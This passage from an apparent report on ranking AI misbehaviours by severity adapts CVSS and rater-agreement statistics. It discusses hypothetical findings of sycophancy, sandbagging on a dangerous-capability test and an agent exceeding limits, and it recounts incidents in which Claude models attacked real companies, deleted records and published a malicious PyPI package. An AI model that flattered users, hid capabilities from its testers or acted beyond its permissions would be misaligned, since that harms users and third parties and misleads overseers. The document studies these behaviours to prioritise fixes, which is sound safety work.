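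One of the two ways CVSS 4.0 can record injury to people is an optional metric described in CERT/CC's *Safety*. Its main values, "negligible" and "present", refer to the harm categories of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. "Present" covers everything from "marginal" to "catastrophic", so one serious injury gets the same value as many deaths. The metric belongs to a supplemental group that never changes the score. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring program, quotes the rule that each organization decides how much weight to give this group.

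The second way of recording safety harm does affect the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists "safety" as a possible impact on other systems when exploiting a flaw could predictably injure someone. An organization can choose this value when it adapts a published score to its own circumstances.

This is how the harms from the three findings fit these categories:

| Finding | Harm | Where CVSS would record it |
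|---|---|---|
| A: endorses mistaken plans | A user loses their savings | Nowhere |
| A: endorses mistaken plans | A user stops taking a medicine and falls ill | Safety, at a stretch |
| A: endorses mistaken plans | A user becomes surer of a false belief or comes to depend on the chatbot | Nowhere |
| B: underperforms on a test | The developer releases the model with weak safeguards | Nowhere |
| C: continues past a limit | The agent reads private files or deletes records | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |
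| C: continues past a limit | The agent overspends | Nowhere |

Using the safety value for finding A would mean treating an ordinary question as the exploitation of a flaw. That value would also apply to nearly every chatbot that discusses health, since a bad enough answer could injure someone, so it wouldn't help rank them.

An analyst could argue that finding B damages integrity, because the developer's records now contain a misleading test result. Under version 3.1, a flaw with a high loss of integrity, no other loss and the easiest possible exploitation scores 7.5. Without the loss of integrity, it scores 0. The finding could therefore be rated high severity or none, depending on how the analyst interprets "integrity", and neither score would reflect what the developer does with the result.

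### Effects of sycophancy on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people on personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

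The sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. The experiment on real conflicts most resembles real use, so its smaller effects are the best guide to finding A. The repair figures measure what people said they would do, and some may have apologised anyway.

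Sycophancy can also stop people from learning that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the example 8-10-12 would fit both the guess and the true rule, so it would raise their confidence without bringing them closer to the answer.

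When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% with GPT-5.1's default behaviour. When GPT-5.1 was instructed to praise users, 11.8% found it, which is no worse than the default. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the flattery, so a rater who looks mainly for a fawning tone may misjudge the harm.

The best counter-evidence comes from a much broader experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

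Despite this bias, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that wasn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Someone can learn useful facts from a biased adviser and still do worse than they would with an unbiased one. A developer deciding what to repair needs to compare the current model with the repaired one, and Cheng and colleagues' comparison is closer to that. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic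 version, which brought people's choices together less than the default did. This suggests that reducing sycophancy could help, but they didn't test a less sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a chatbot, from one that prioritised accuracy to one that agreed with almost anything. They found no significant differences between the versions in how often 200 people changed their opinions after a discussion, or in the quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with the chatbot's feedback. But each version had only about 50 users per experiment. A study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two groups.

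Effects on wellbeing may take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). Their preference for advice from friends and family over AI was also 0.37 points weaker (0.19 standard deviations). Sycophancy had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility or the time they spent with other people.

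A related trait, acting like a friend, has a similar mix of effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Versions that sought a relationship left users about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than versions that avoided one. The month of use did not discernibly benefit users' psychosocial health.

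In a British trial with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice, but their wellbeing didn't improve (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). A rater can therefore assume that a fair share of bad endorsements lead to action. If the worst outcomes of finding A, such as serious illness after stopping a medicine, occur in 1 of 10,000 users, none of these trials is large enough to measure them.

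### Small harms across many conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how common sycophancy is in ordinary advice. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among roughly 639,000 conversations. An automatic grader classed Claude's responses as sycophantic in 9% of these cases, and in 25% of those about relationships. About 0.5% of all the conversations therefore contained sycophantic guidance.

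Severe cases are rarer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for replies that could distort a user's view of reality. They found severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations, such as those where the model confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

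At the same scale, about 530,000 conversations would contain sycophantic guidance, seven times the number of severe cases. The sycophantic cases would do more harm in total unless the average severe case did at least seven times as much harm as the average sycophantic one. To judge which group does more harm, a developer therefore needs at least a rough ratio between the harms of the two average cases, which labels such as "mild" and "severe" don't provide.

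Rating transcripts one at a time makes it hard to find that ratio. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and some users who regret acting on a chatbot's advice never return to say so. Anthropic notes that one can't tell from a transcript whether Claude changed the person's mind or whom they would have asked instead. In the three-week trial, a rater reading any one conversation would have seen a friendly chat about a personal problem, with no sign that the user was becoming less satisfied with other people.

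An effect that looks small on average can also push many people past a serious threshold. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve and 5% of people are below the level at which they need help. If everyone's wellbeing falls by 0.20 standard deviations, the share rises to about 7.4%. Among 100 million users, that is 2.4 million more people. A rating of "negligible" per conversation can therefore be badly wrong for a whole service, although the trial doesn't show that sycophancy has such an effect on wellbeing.

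User approval is a poor substitute for a harm rating. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the default.

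### Sandbagging and the decisions that rely on tests

In finding B, the model underperforms on a dangerous-capability test. The direct harm is one misleading number, and the test may run only once before a release, so multiplying direct harm by frequency gives almost zero. That calculation misses the harm that comes from what the developer does based on the number.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If it can, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm. Strong safeguards would prevent this harm but would do 20 units of harm themselves by blocking some legitimate work. A model with the dangerous ability always hides it when tested.

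| The developer's situation | Decision | Expected cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Has a test that works | Adds strong safeguards only if the model has the ability | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| Trusts a test that the model defeats | Always uses ordinary safeguards | 10% × 1,000 = 100 |
| Knows that the test is worthless | Always uses strong safeguards | 20 |

If this developer trusts the test, it loses 98 units to sandbagging. Learning that the test is worthless is enough to prevent 80 units of that loss, because the developer can then add the safeguards as a precaution. Repairing the test prevents the other 18. Finding B should therefore get immediate attention, but the repair may belong lower in the queue once the developer has stopped relying on the test.

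A false low score would do no indirect harm if no decision depended on the test, for example because the developer was going to use strong safeguards anyway. A rater should therefore ask which decision would have been different with the right score, and count only the harm that resulted from that difference. Otherwise, the rater could attribute every cyberattack that involves the model to finding B, and then count the same attacks again under a separate finding about weak safeguards.

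Sandbagging can also distort the ratings of other findings. An agent that ignores a refused permission, as in finding C, is mostly a nuisance if it can't break into anything, but dangerous if it is a skilled hacker. If the model hides that skill on a test, C's harm rating will be too low. If the hidden skill raises the true harm from 100 units to 10,000, the developer would underestimate C's expected harm a hundredfold, even with a perfect estimate of its frequency. Scoring B and C separately doesn't capture how hiding the skill distorts the order of the list.

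### What an agent can reach

Finding C, the agent that continues past a limit, does no damage in a sealed test environment but could do a great deal of damage with access to a company's bank account. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four real incidents that illustrate this, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is usual in such exercises, they ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

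In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

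Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The same upload could have done much more damage if ordinary users had installed it, and would have done none if the exercise had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth.

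Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning, and it doesn't describe the incidents as goal misgeneralization. The incidents may therefore have a different cause from finding C, but their harm is difficult to rate for the same reason.

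The models' own conduct also mattered. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed parts of the run. Mythos 5 kept going when researchers edited its transcript to make the signs of a real system clearer, and abandoned its original route for the upload only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet. The misconfiguration wasn't necessary for such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions.

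In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Nobody was hurt, so a rating based on damage would be zero for all three models despite the large difference in their conduct. Rating conduct and damage separately is more informative.

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, after studying the models' reasoning more closely, it considered them serious misalignment, although the damage from them hadn't changed.

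To estimate the damage from an agent in general use, a developer has to average over settings. Suppose continuing past a limit costs $10 in 99% of cases, where the agent is working on copies of files, and $100,000 in the other 1%, where it controls live payments. The average is about $1,010, of which the payment cases account for $1,000, so a hard limit on payments would remove almost all the harm without any retraining. Rating the worst case, as CVSS would, gives $100,000. That would overstate the average about a hundredfold and would not show that the harm is concentrated in a few settings.

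### Reversibility

The security vendor Rapid7 (2023) explains that CVSS version 4.0 has a Recovery metric, which records whether a system recovers automatically, needs a person to restore it, or can't recover. Like the supplemental Safety metric, Recovery doesn't change the score.

Stopping a model's misbehaviour is often much easier than undoing its effects. Withdrawing a sycophantic chatbot prevents further bad advice but doesn't return the savings someone lost by following its earlier advice. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't recall private data that strangers have copied. If a model turns out to have sandbagged, its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

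Irreversible harm should not always get extra points. Suppose one misbehaviour costs $1,000 a day until somebody repairs it, and another has a 1% chance each day of destroying data worth $100,000. Both have an expected harm of $1,000 a day. If the $100,000 includes everything the owner would permanently lose, adding points for irreversibility counts the same loss twice.

The better reason to repair the second misbehaviour first is that the estimates may be wrong. If the first actually costs $10,000 a day, the developer will probably notice within days and can move it up the queue. But if the data in the second case are actually worth $1 million, the developer may find out only after losing them. Irreversibility therefore matters most when nobody is confident about the size of the harm.

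### When one guess determines the average

Estimates of very large harms can differ by factors of thousands. Suppose ten people estimate the damage if finding B leads to the release of a dangerous model. Nine say $1 million and one says $10 billion. The mean is about $1 billion, a thousand times the median of $1 million. If the other nine doubled their estimates, the mean would rise by less than 0.1%, so a rating based on the mean depends almost entirely on one person's estimate.

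There is a good case for accepting that result. If the estimates reflect a real 10% chance of a $10 billion loss, the expected harm is about $1 billion, and using the median would ignore nearly all of it. The worst case can also be more severe than past incidents suggest. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that the four incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. A rater who had ruled out anything worse than past incidents would have set the limit too low.

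The case for a cap is that one person's guess of 10% shouldn't be treated as a measured probability. People can imagine a way for almost any misbehaviour to lead to a catastrophe, and if their guesses count in full, the ranking depends on who imagines the worst outcomes. Raters who want their own findings fixed would also have a reason to exaggerate. A developer can't easily correct for this, because there are too few catastrophes to show which raters are good at predicting them.

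A cap on harm solves the problem by treating a $10 billion loss like, say, a $10 million one, so it has the same drawback as the capped scales discussed earlier. Limiting each rater's influence makes more sense. Raters could separately estimate the probability of a $10 billion loss, and the developer could take the median. If nine people said 1 in 100,000 and one said 1 in 10, the median would add $100,000 to the expected harm, while the mean would add about $100 million. This doesn't settle who is right, but the raters would be disagreeing about a probability, and they could argue for their estimates by describing the steps that would lead to the loss.

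The developer may not need a precise probability. Suppose finding B would normally cost $1 million, and the next finding in the queue has an expected harm of $5 million and takes equally long to fix. B should come first if the possible $10 billion loss adds more than $4 million to its expected harm, which requires a probability above 4 in 10,000. The raters then only have to decide whether the probability is above or below that figure. An estimate of 1 in 100 would put B first, and 1 in 1,000,000 would put it second. If the raters can't agree whether the probability is above or below the threshold, averaging their guesses won't make the ranking reliable.

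## How far raters agree

A severity ranking also depends on who does the rating. When Mell and colleagues tested the CVSS formula, they gave experts completed sets of answers and asked which set was worse. Analysts normally work out the answers themselves from a written description of a flaw. In a study of this step, professional raters disagreed on basic questions, and many later contradicted their own ratings.

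### Eight flaws and 196 raters

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of these eight flaws under version 3.1:

- Two flaws, one in Google Chrome and one in Adobe Acrobat, let a malicious PDF run an attacker's code.
- Two were cases of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's browser. In the *reflected* case, the victim has to click on a prepared link. In the *stored* case, the code sits on a web page and runs for anyone who opens it.
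- One was an SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database.
- One was in a group of banking apps that didn't check which server they were talking to, so an attacker could intercept the traffic.
- Two were weaknesses that do no damage by themselves: a server that reveals its software version, and a missing protection for browser cookies.

The researchers focused on three questions that experts in a pilot study had found contentious: where the attacker must be (attack vector), whether someone other than the attacker must do something (user interaction), and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's security boundary (scope).

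| Flaw | Question | Main answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Banking apps | Attack vector | About 60% network, 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | 76% required | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | 58% required | 0.02 |
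| Five of the flaws | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

- Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. One participant said of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." If the two possible answers for scope are coded as 0 and 1, random answers have a variance of 0.25. A 60–40 split has a variance of 0.24, so its coefficient is 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 0.04.

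The coefficient of 0.75 for the banking apps overstates agreement. It spaces the answers equally, so the gap between "network" and "adjacent network" counts as half the gap between "network" and "local", but in the CVSS formula it is about three-quarters as large. Changing the banking flaw's official answer from "network" to "adjacent network" lowers its score from 7.4 to 6.8 and its rating from high to medium.

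The Chrome flaw has an official score of 8.8. The score falls to 7.8 if a rater answers "local" for the attack vector, and rises to 9.6, which is critical, if the rater answers "changed" for scope. Raters could defend either answer on the attack vector, because the PDF arrives over a network but does its damage when a program on the victim's computer opens it. The official guidance is to answer "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat, but it is spread across several documents, and over 30% of participants had never consulted them.

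Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often participants matched the official answers. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered seven questions about its finer points. The measured personal factors explained only about 12% of the variation between participants, so choosing more senior raters probably wouldn't help much, though clearer questions might. CVSS version 4.0 has since replaced the scope question with separate ratings of the damage to other systems.

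Some raters also chose their answers to reach the score they wanted. The two weaknesses that do no damage by themselves should score 0 under the specification, but only 9.2% and 7.1% of raters gave them a 0. One participant reported choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. Raters could be tempted to do the same with finding B, because its score depends on whether they count a misleading test result as a loss of integrity.

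The study probably overstates disagreement in everyday work, since Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked contentious questions, and participants had only a short description of each flaw. Participants also reported that about 10 people are usually involved in an assessment at their workplace, and 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. But the flaws were familiar ones, including the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

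### The same raters nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 participants again scored two of the flaws they had rated in it, mixed in with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues compared the old and new severity bands (none, low, medium, high or critical) of the repeated flaws.

| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Same band | Lower band | Higher band | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
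| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing cookie protection | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |
| All four | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 | 43% |

The paper's abstract says that 68% of participants gave different severity ratings, while FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, a summary from the researchers' university, says that 35% to 55% did so, depending on the flaw. These figures are consistent if the 68% refers to people who changed at least one of their two ratings, which would be 40 of the 59 participants. Since there were 51 changes in total, 11 people would have changed both ratings and 29 only one.

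The result would be almost the same if each person's two ratings changed independently. In that case, 61% of the group that scored the first two flaws and 75% of the group that scored the other two would have changed at least one rating, an average of 68%. The 43% figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a single rating, because the share of people who change at least one rating grows with the number of flaws each person rates.

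The changes went up about as often as down, so they look like random error rather than a general shift towards stricter or more lenient scoring. Some may have been small, since a move from 6.9 to 7.0 counts as a change of band. They can't all come from the three contentious questions. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw, every combination of answers on user interaction and scope gives a medium score if the other answers are the official ones. Anyone whose rating left the medium band must therefore have differed from the official answers on another question, such as how much data the attacker could reach.

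Participants knew about these problems, but most still wanted to keep CVSS. About three-quarters agreed that it was useful, almost half that it was too inconsistent, and a large majority that scores depend on who calculates them. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." That position is reasonable, because the questions let two people who disagree about scope see where they disagree, which they couldn't do if each had just written down a number.

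### Similar descriptions with different scores

Published scores for similar vulnerabilities vary too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *The Flaw Within*, examined 124,034 records from NVD. They used software to group records with similar descriptions, then extracted details that affect severity, such as whether the attacker needs an account. They flagged any group in which these details matched but the scores differed. The flagged groups contained 12,866 records, about 10% of the total.

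The figure of 12,866 appears to include every record in a flagged group, even if only one score differed from the rest, so it isn't a count of wrong scores. A pair with scores of 6.8 and 7.2 also counts as inconsistent. The software was only 79% accurate on a sample the researchers had sorted by hand. The results for identical descriptions are more reliable because they don't depend on judging similarity. Of 2,234 groups with identical descriptions, 528 (24%) had differing scores.

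Different scores for identical descriptions don't prove that a rater made a mistake. In the paper's main example, three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product had the same description but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The researchers looked up the original reports and found that all three scores were right. The flaws were different, and somebody had apparently copied the description of the worst one into the other two records.

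The question about access rights caused the most inconsistency in the NVD. Scope caused little, but in Wunder and colleagues' survey, agreement on scope was close to chance. This may be because NVD's analysts share a working rule for scope and independent raters don't. A developer could get the same consistency by writing down its rulings on difficult cases, although a shared rule can also lead all the raters to the same wrong answer.

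### A critical score for an invented flaw

Analysts usually rate a report of a flaw without examining the flaw directly, so even a careful rating is worthless if the report is false. In late July 2026, a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database program built into many other programs. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabricated, probably by a language model.

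Berger, a researcher at the security firm JFrog, checked six of them in detail. One attributed the problem to a function that didn't exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. None of the sample attacks caused a crash when Berger ran them.

Some of the advisories had already become official CVE records. NVD listed one of the invented flaws at 9.8. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, gave the same flaw 10.0 but had cut the score to 7.6 by the time Berger checked again the next day. According to *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), NIST, CISA and the Dutch cybersecurity centre relayed the warning with the score of 10.

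Hipp (2026), who created SQLite, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE issued the records and never contacted SQLite's developers. MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that organizations issuing CVE numbers for other people's software mostly work on an honour system, because they often lack the money or equipment to reproduce the reported flaws.

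The critical scores were reasonable for the flaws as described. The agencies' agreement added almost no evidence, since they all relied on the same text. A developer should therefore reproduce a reported misbehaviour before asking anyone to rate it. For finding C, this could mean giving the agent the same task and the same spending cap. Finding B is harder to check this way, because a second low score may only confirm that the model can't do the task.

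### Language models as severity raters

Language models can rate reports much faster than people, but how a report is written easily changes their ratings. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws. The software's vendor and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on CVSS answers for each report.

With the best instructions, a model chose the right severity band for 49.58% of the 240 reports, compared with 39.17% for always answering "medium". Further training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and current ones may well do better.

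The models' errors mostly went upwards. Under every set of instructions, each model scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When given an example to follow, no model recognised more than 1 of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues identify three mistakes behind this:

- The models treated what a flaw could lead to as something the report had demonstrated.
- They treated a large amount of damage as a change of scope, although scope only concerns whether the damage crosses a security boundary.
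- They assumed the worst when information was missing.

One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. A newer model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The same model scored it 4.2 when the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the reporter's observations.

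People who report flaws usually earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to describe the worst that could happen. A low score is also harder to support than a high one, which needs only one plausible attack. To justify a low score, a rater must be confident that no worse attack exists, and a report seldom provides grounds for that confidence.

The accuracy figures depend partly on the choice of rules. Feng and colleagues treat assuming the worst about missing information as an error, but NVD's analysts do this as a matter of policy. The researchers examined four reports closely, and two published sets of ratings disagreed on three of them. When Wunder and colleagues' participants repeated their ratings, they chose the same band only 57% of the time. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but a model that matches an agreed label half the time may not be much less reliable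 than a person working alone.

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched open-source software for flaws and rated their severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Another 28.2% were real but less severe, and the remaining 9.4% weren't real. In an earlier check of 198 reports, contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's rating about 90% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*.

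Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, information that a model reading the code may lack. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Stenberg maintains curl, whose team decided that 19 of 34 published Glasswing reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

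Part of the gap would appear even if Claude weren't biased. Anthropic (2026) prioritizes findings rated critical or high when reporting to maintainers. If ratings contain random error, many of these findings will have been rated too high by chance, and a second rater will tend to rate them lower. To measure the bias, Anthropic would have to send maintainers a random sample of findings, including some that Claude had rated low.

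### Measuring agreement about AI misbehaviour

Raters often assess misbehaviours by reading transcripts and deciding whether each contains a severe case. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which two raters give the same verdict. This share can be very misleading when severe cases are rare. Transluce's grader found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public coding sessions it read. Two raters who each flagged 1.8% of sessions at random would still agree on 96.5% of them, because both would leave most sessions unflagged.

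*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 chatbot replies about medicines and each flag 10 as dangerous, but only 5 replies appear on both lists. They agree on 5 dangerous replies and 85 safe ones, or 90% of the total. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The most important fact for a developer building a repair queue is that each clinician judged half of the replies the other flagged to be safe.

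Clear definitions and practice can help raters agree. Wunder and colleagues had two researchers sort 311 written comments from their survey using a shared list of 21 categories. The two first practised on 40 comments and discussed their disagreements. Kappa was above 0.75 for 11 categories and above 0.4 for another 7. Sorting survey comments is easier than judging harm, but it resembles reading transcripts with a rubric. Even on this easier task, agreement was much better for some categories than for others, so a developer should measure it separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

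Model graders need the same check. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, language models were good at spotting unambiguous cheating by coding agents, but human reviewers are also most likely to agree on those cases. In finding A, the line between encouragement and sycophancy is blurred, so a grader could match one careful person closely and another poorly. Comparing the grader with several people would show whether it disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

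A rating can change because of new evidence as well as error. Anthropic judged its models' break-ins more serious after learning more about the models' reasoning. To measure random error, a developer has to give raters the same evidence twice.

### How often rating errors reverse the order

Suppose two findings have true scores of 7 and 8, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If each finding is rated once, the lower-scoring finding will be rated higher 24% of the time. This happens when its error exceeds the other finding's error by more than 1 point. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so 1 point is 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations, and 24% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.71 standard deviations above its mean.

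Averaging four independent ratings of each finding halves the standard deviation of the error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. The gap is then 1.41 standard deviations, and the chance of a reversal falls to 8%. Getting that chance below 1% takes 11 raters.

| True gap between the findings | One rater | Four raters | Sixteen raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 24% | 8% |
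| 1 point | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 8% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |

A standard deviation of 1 is plausible for CVSS scores. For the Chrome flaw, the splits over attack vector and scope would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 if raters answered those two questions independently and agreed on the other six. Disagreement about any of the other six would increase it.

Rating errors matter more in a long queue, since every additional finding is another chance to rate one too high. If one finding has a true score of 8 and nine others have a true score of 7, single ratings put the most severe finding first only 34% of the time. With four raters, this rises to 67%.

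Having four raters score every finding takes four times as much work as having one, and most of that work would be wasted on findings whose scores are far apart. A team could instead rate every finding once, then get more ratings where the scores are close and the order affects what gets fixed. The raters should score each case separately before discussing it, because if some adjust their scores after hearing another's, the team has fewer than four independent ratings.

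### Shared bias and different values

Averaging raters' scores only removes errors that differ between raters. A bias they all share remains, and it can change the ranking if it affects some findings more than others. For example, raters may all score vivid reports too high. If every rater scores everything a point too high, the ranking stays the same.

Suppose two findings have true scores of 7 and 8. All raters tend to overrate the first by 1.5 points, so their ratings of it centre on 8.5, but they rate the second correctly. Adding raters then makes the wrong order look better supported, because it appears 64% of the time with a single rating of each finding, 76% with four raters and 92% with sixteen.

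Raters usually share only part of their error. If they share half of their error variance on each finding, four raters reverse the original pair, whose true scores are 7 and 8, about 19% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors are independent. Even an unlimited number of raters would reverse it 16% of the time. Repeated runs of one language model are likely to share much of their error, because they use the same weights and the same report. A panel of people and different models should share less error, but a false or exaggerated report could still mislead all of them. A developer can detect a shared bias only by comparing the ratings with something outside the panel, such as measured losses.

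Raters may also agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. Suppose a panel of ten rates finding A, the chatbot that endorses mistaken plans, and finding C, the agent that continues past a limit. Six raters care most about the worst single outcome and give A a 4 and C an 8. The other four care most about how many people are affected and give A a 9 and C a 3. Both findings average 6. If someone who shares the minority's view replaces one of the six, A scores one point higher than C. If someone who shares the majority's view replaces one of the four, C scores one point higher than A.

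More raters would only measure the mix of opinions more precisely. Incentives can cause a similar split. The finder of a flaw may be paid by severity while the maintainer has to repair it, or a laboratory and an outside researcher may dispute how serious a jailbreak is. Asking raters for separate estimates of the number of people affected and the damage to each would at least show whether they disagree about the facts. Someone responsible for the product then has to decide how much weight to give a rare disaster compared with a common small harm.

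## Severity schemes written for AI systems

When few schemes existed for AI, researchers tried rating attacks on language models with schemes written for ordinary software, and the ratings barely differed between attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, has since extended CVSS to AI agents. Microsoft and Red Hat sort AI flaws into severity categories, and Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The designers of all these schemes were mainly thinking of attackers, so findings A, B and C get either no rating or one that barely reflects the harm they cause.

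### Older schemes applied to language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The types included jailbreaks, prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input), copying a model through its answers, and poisoning its training data. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other schemes: SSVC (a decision tree), the OWASP Risk Rating, and DREAD (an older method from Microsoft).

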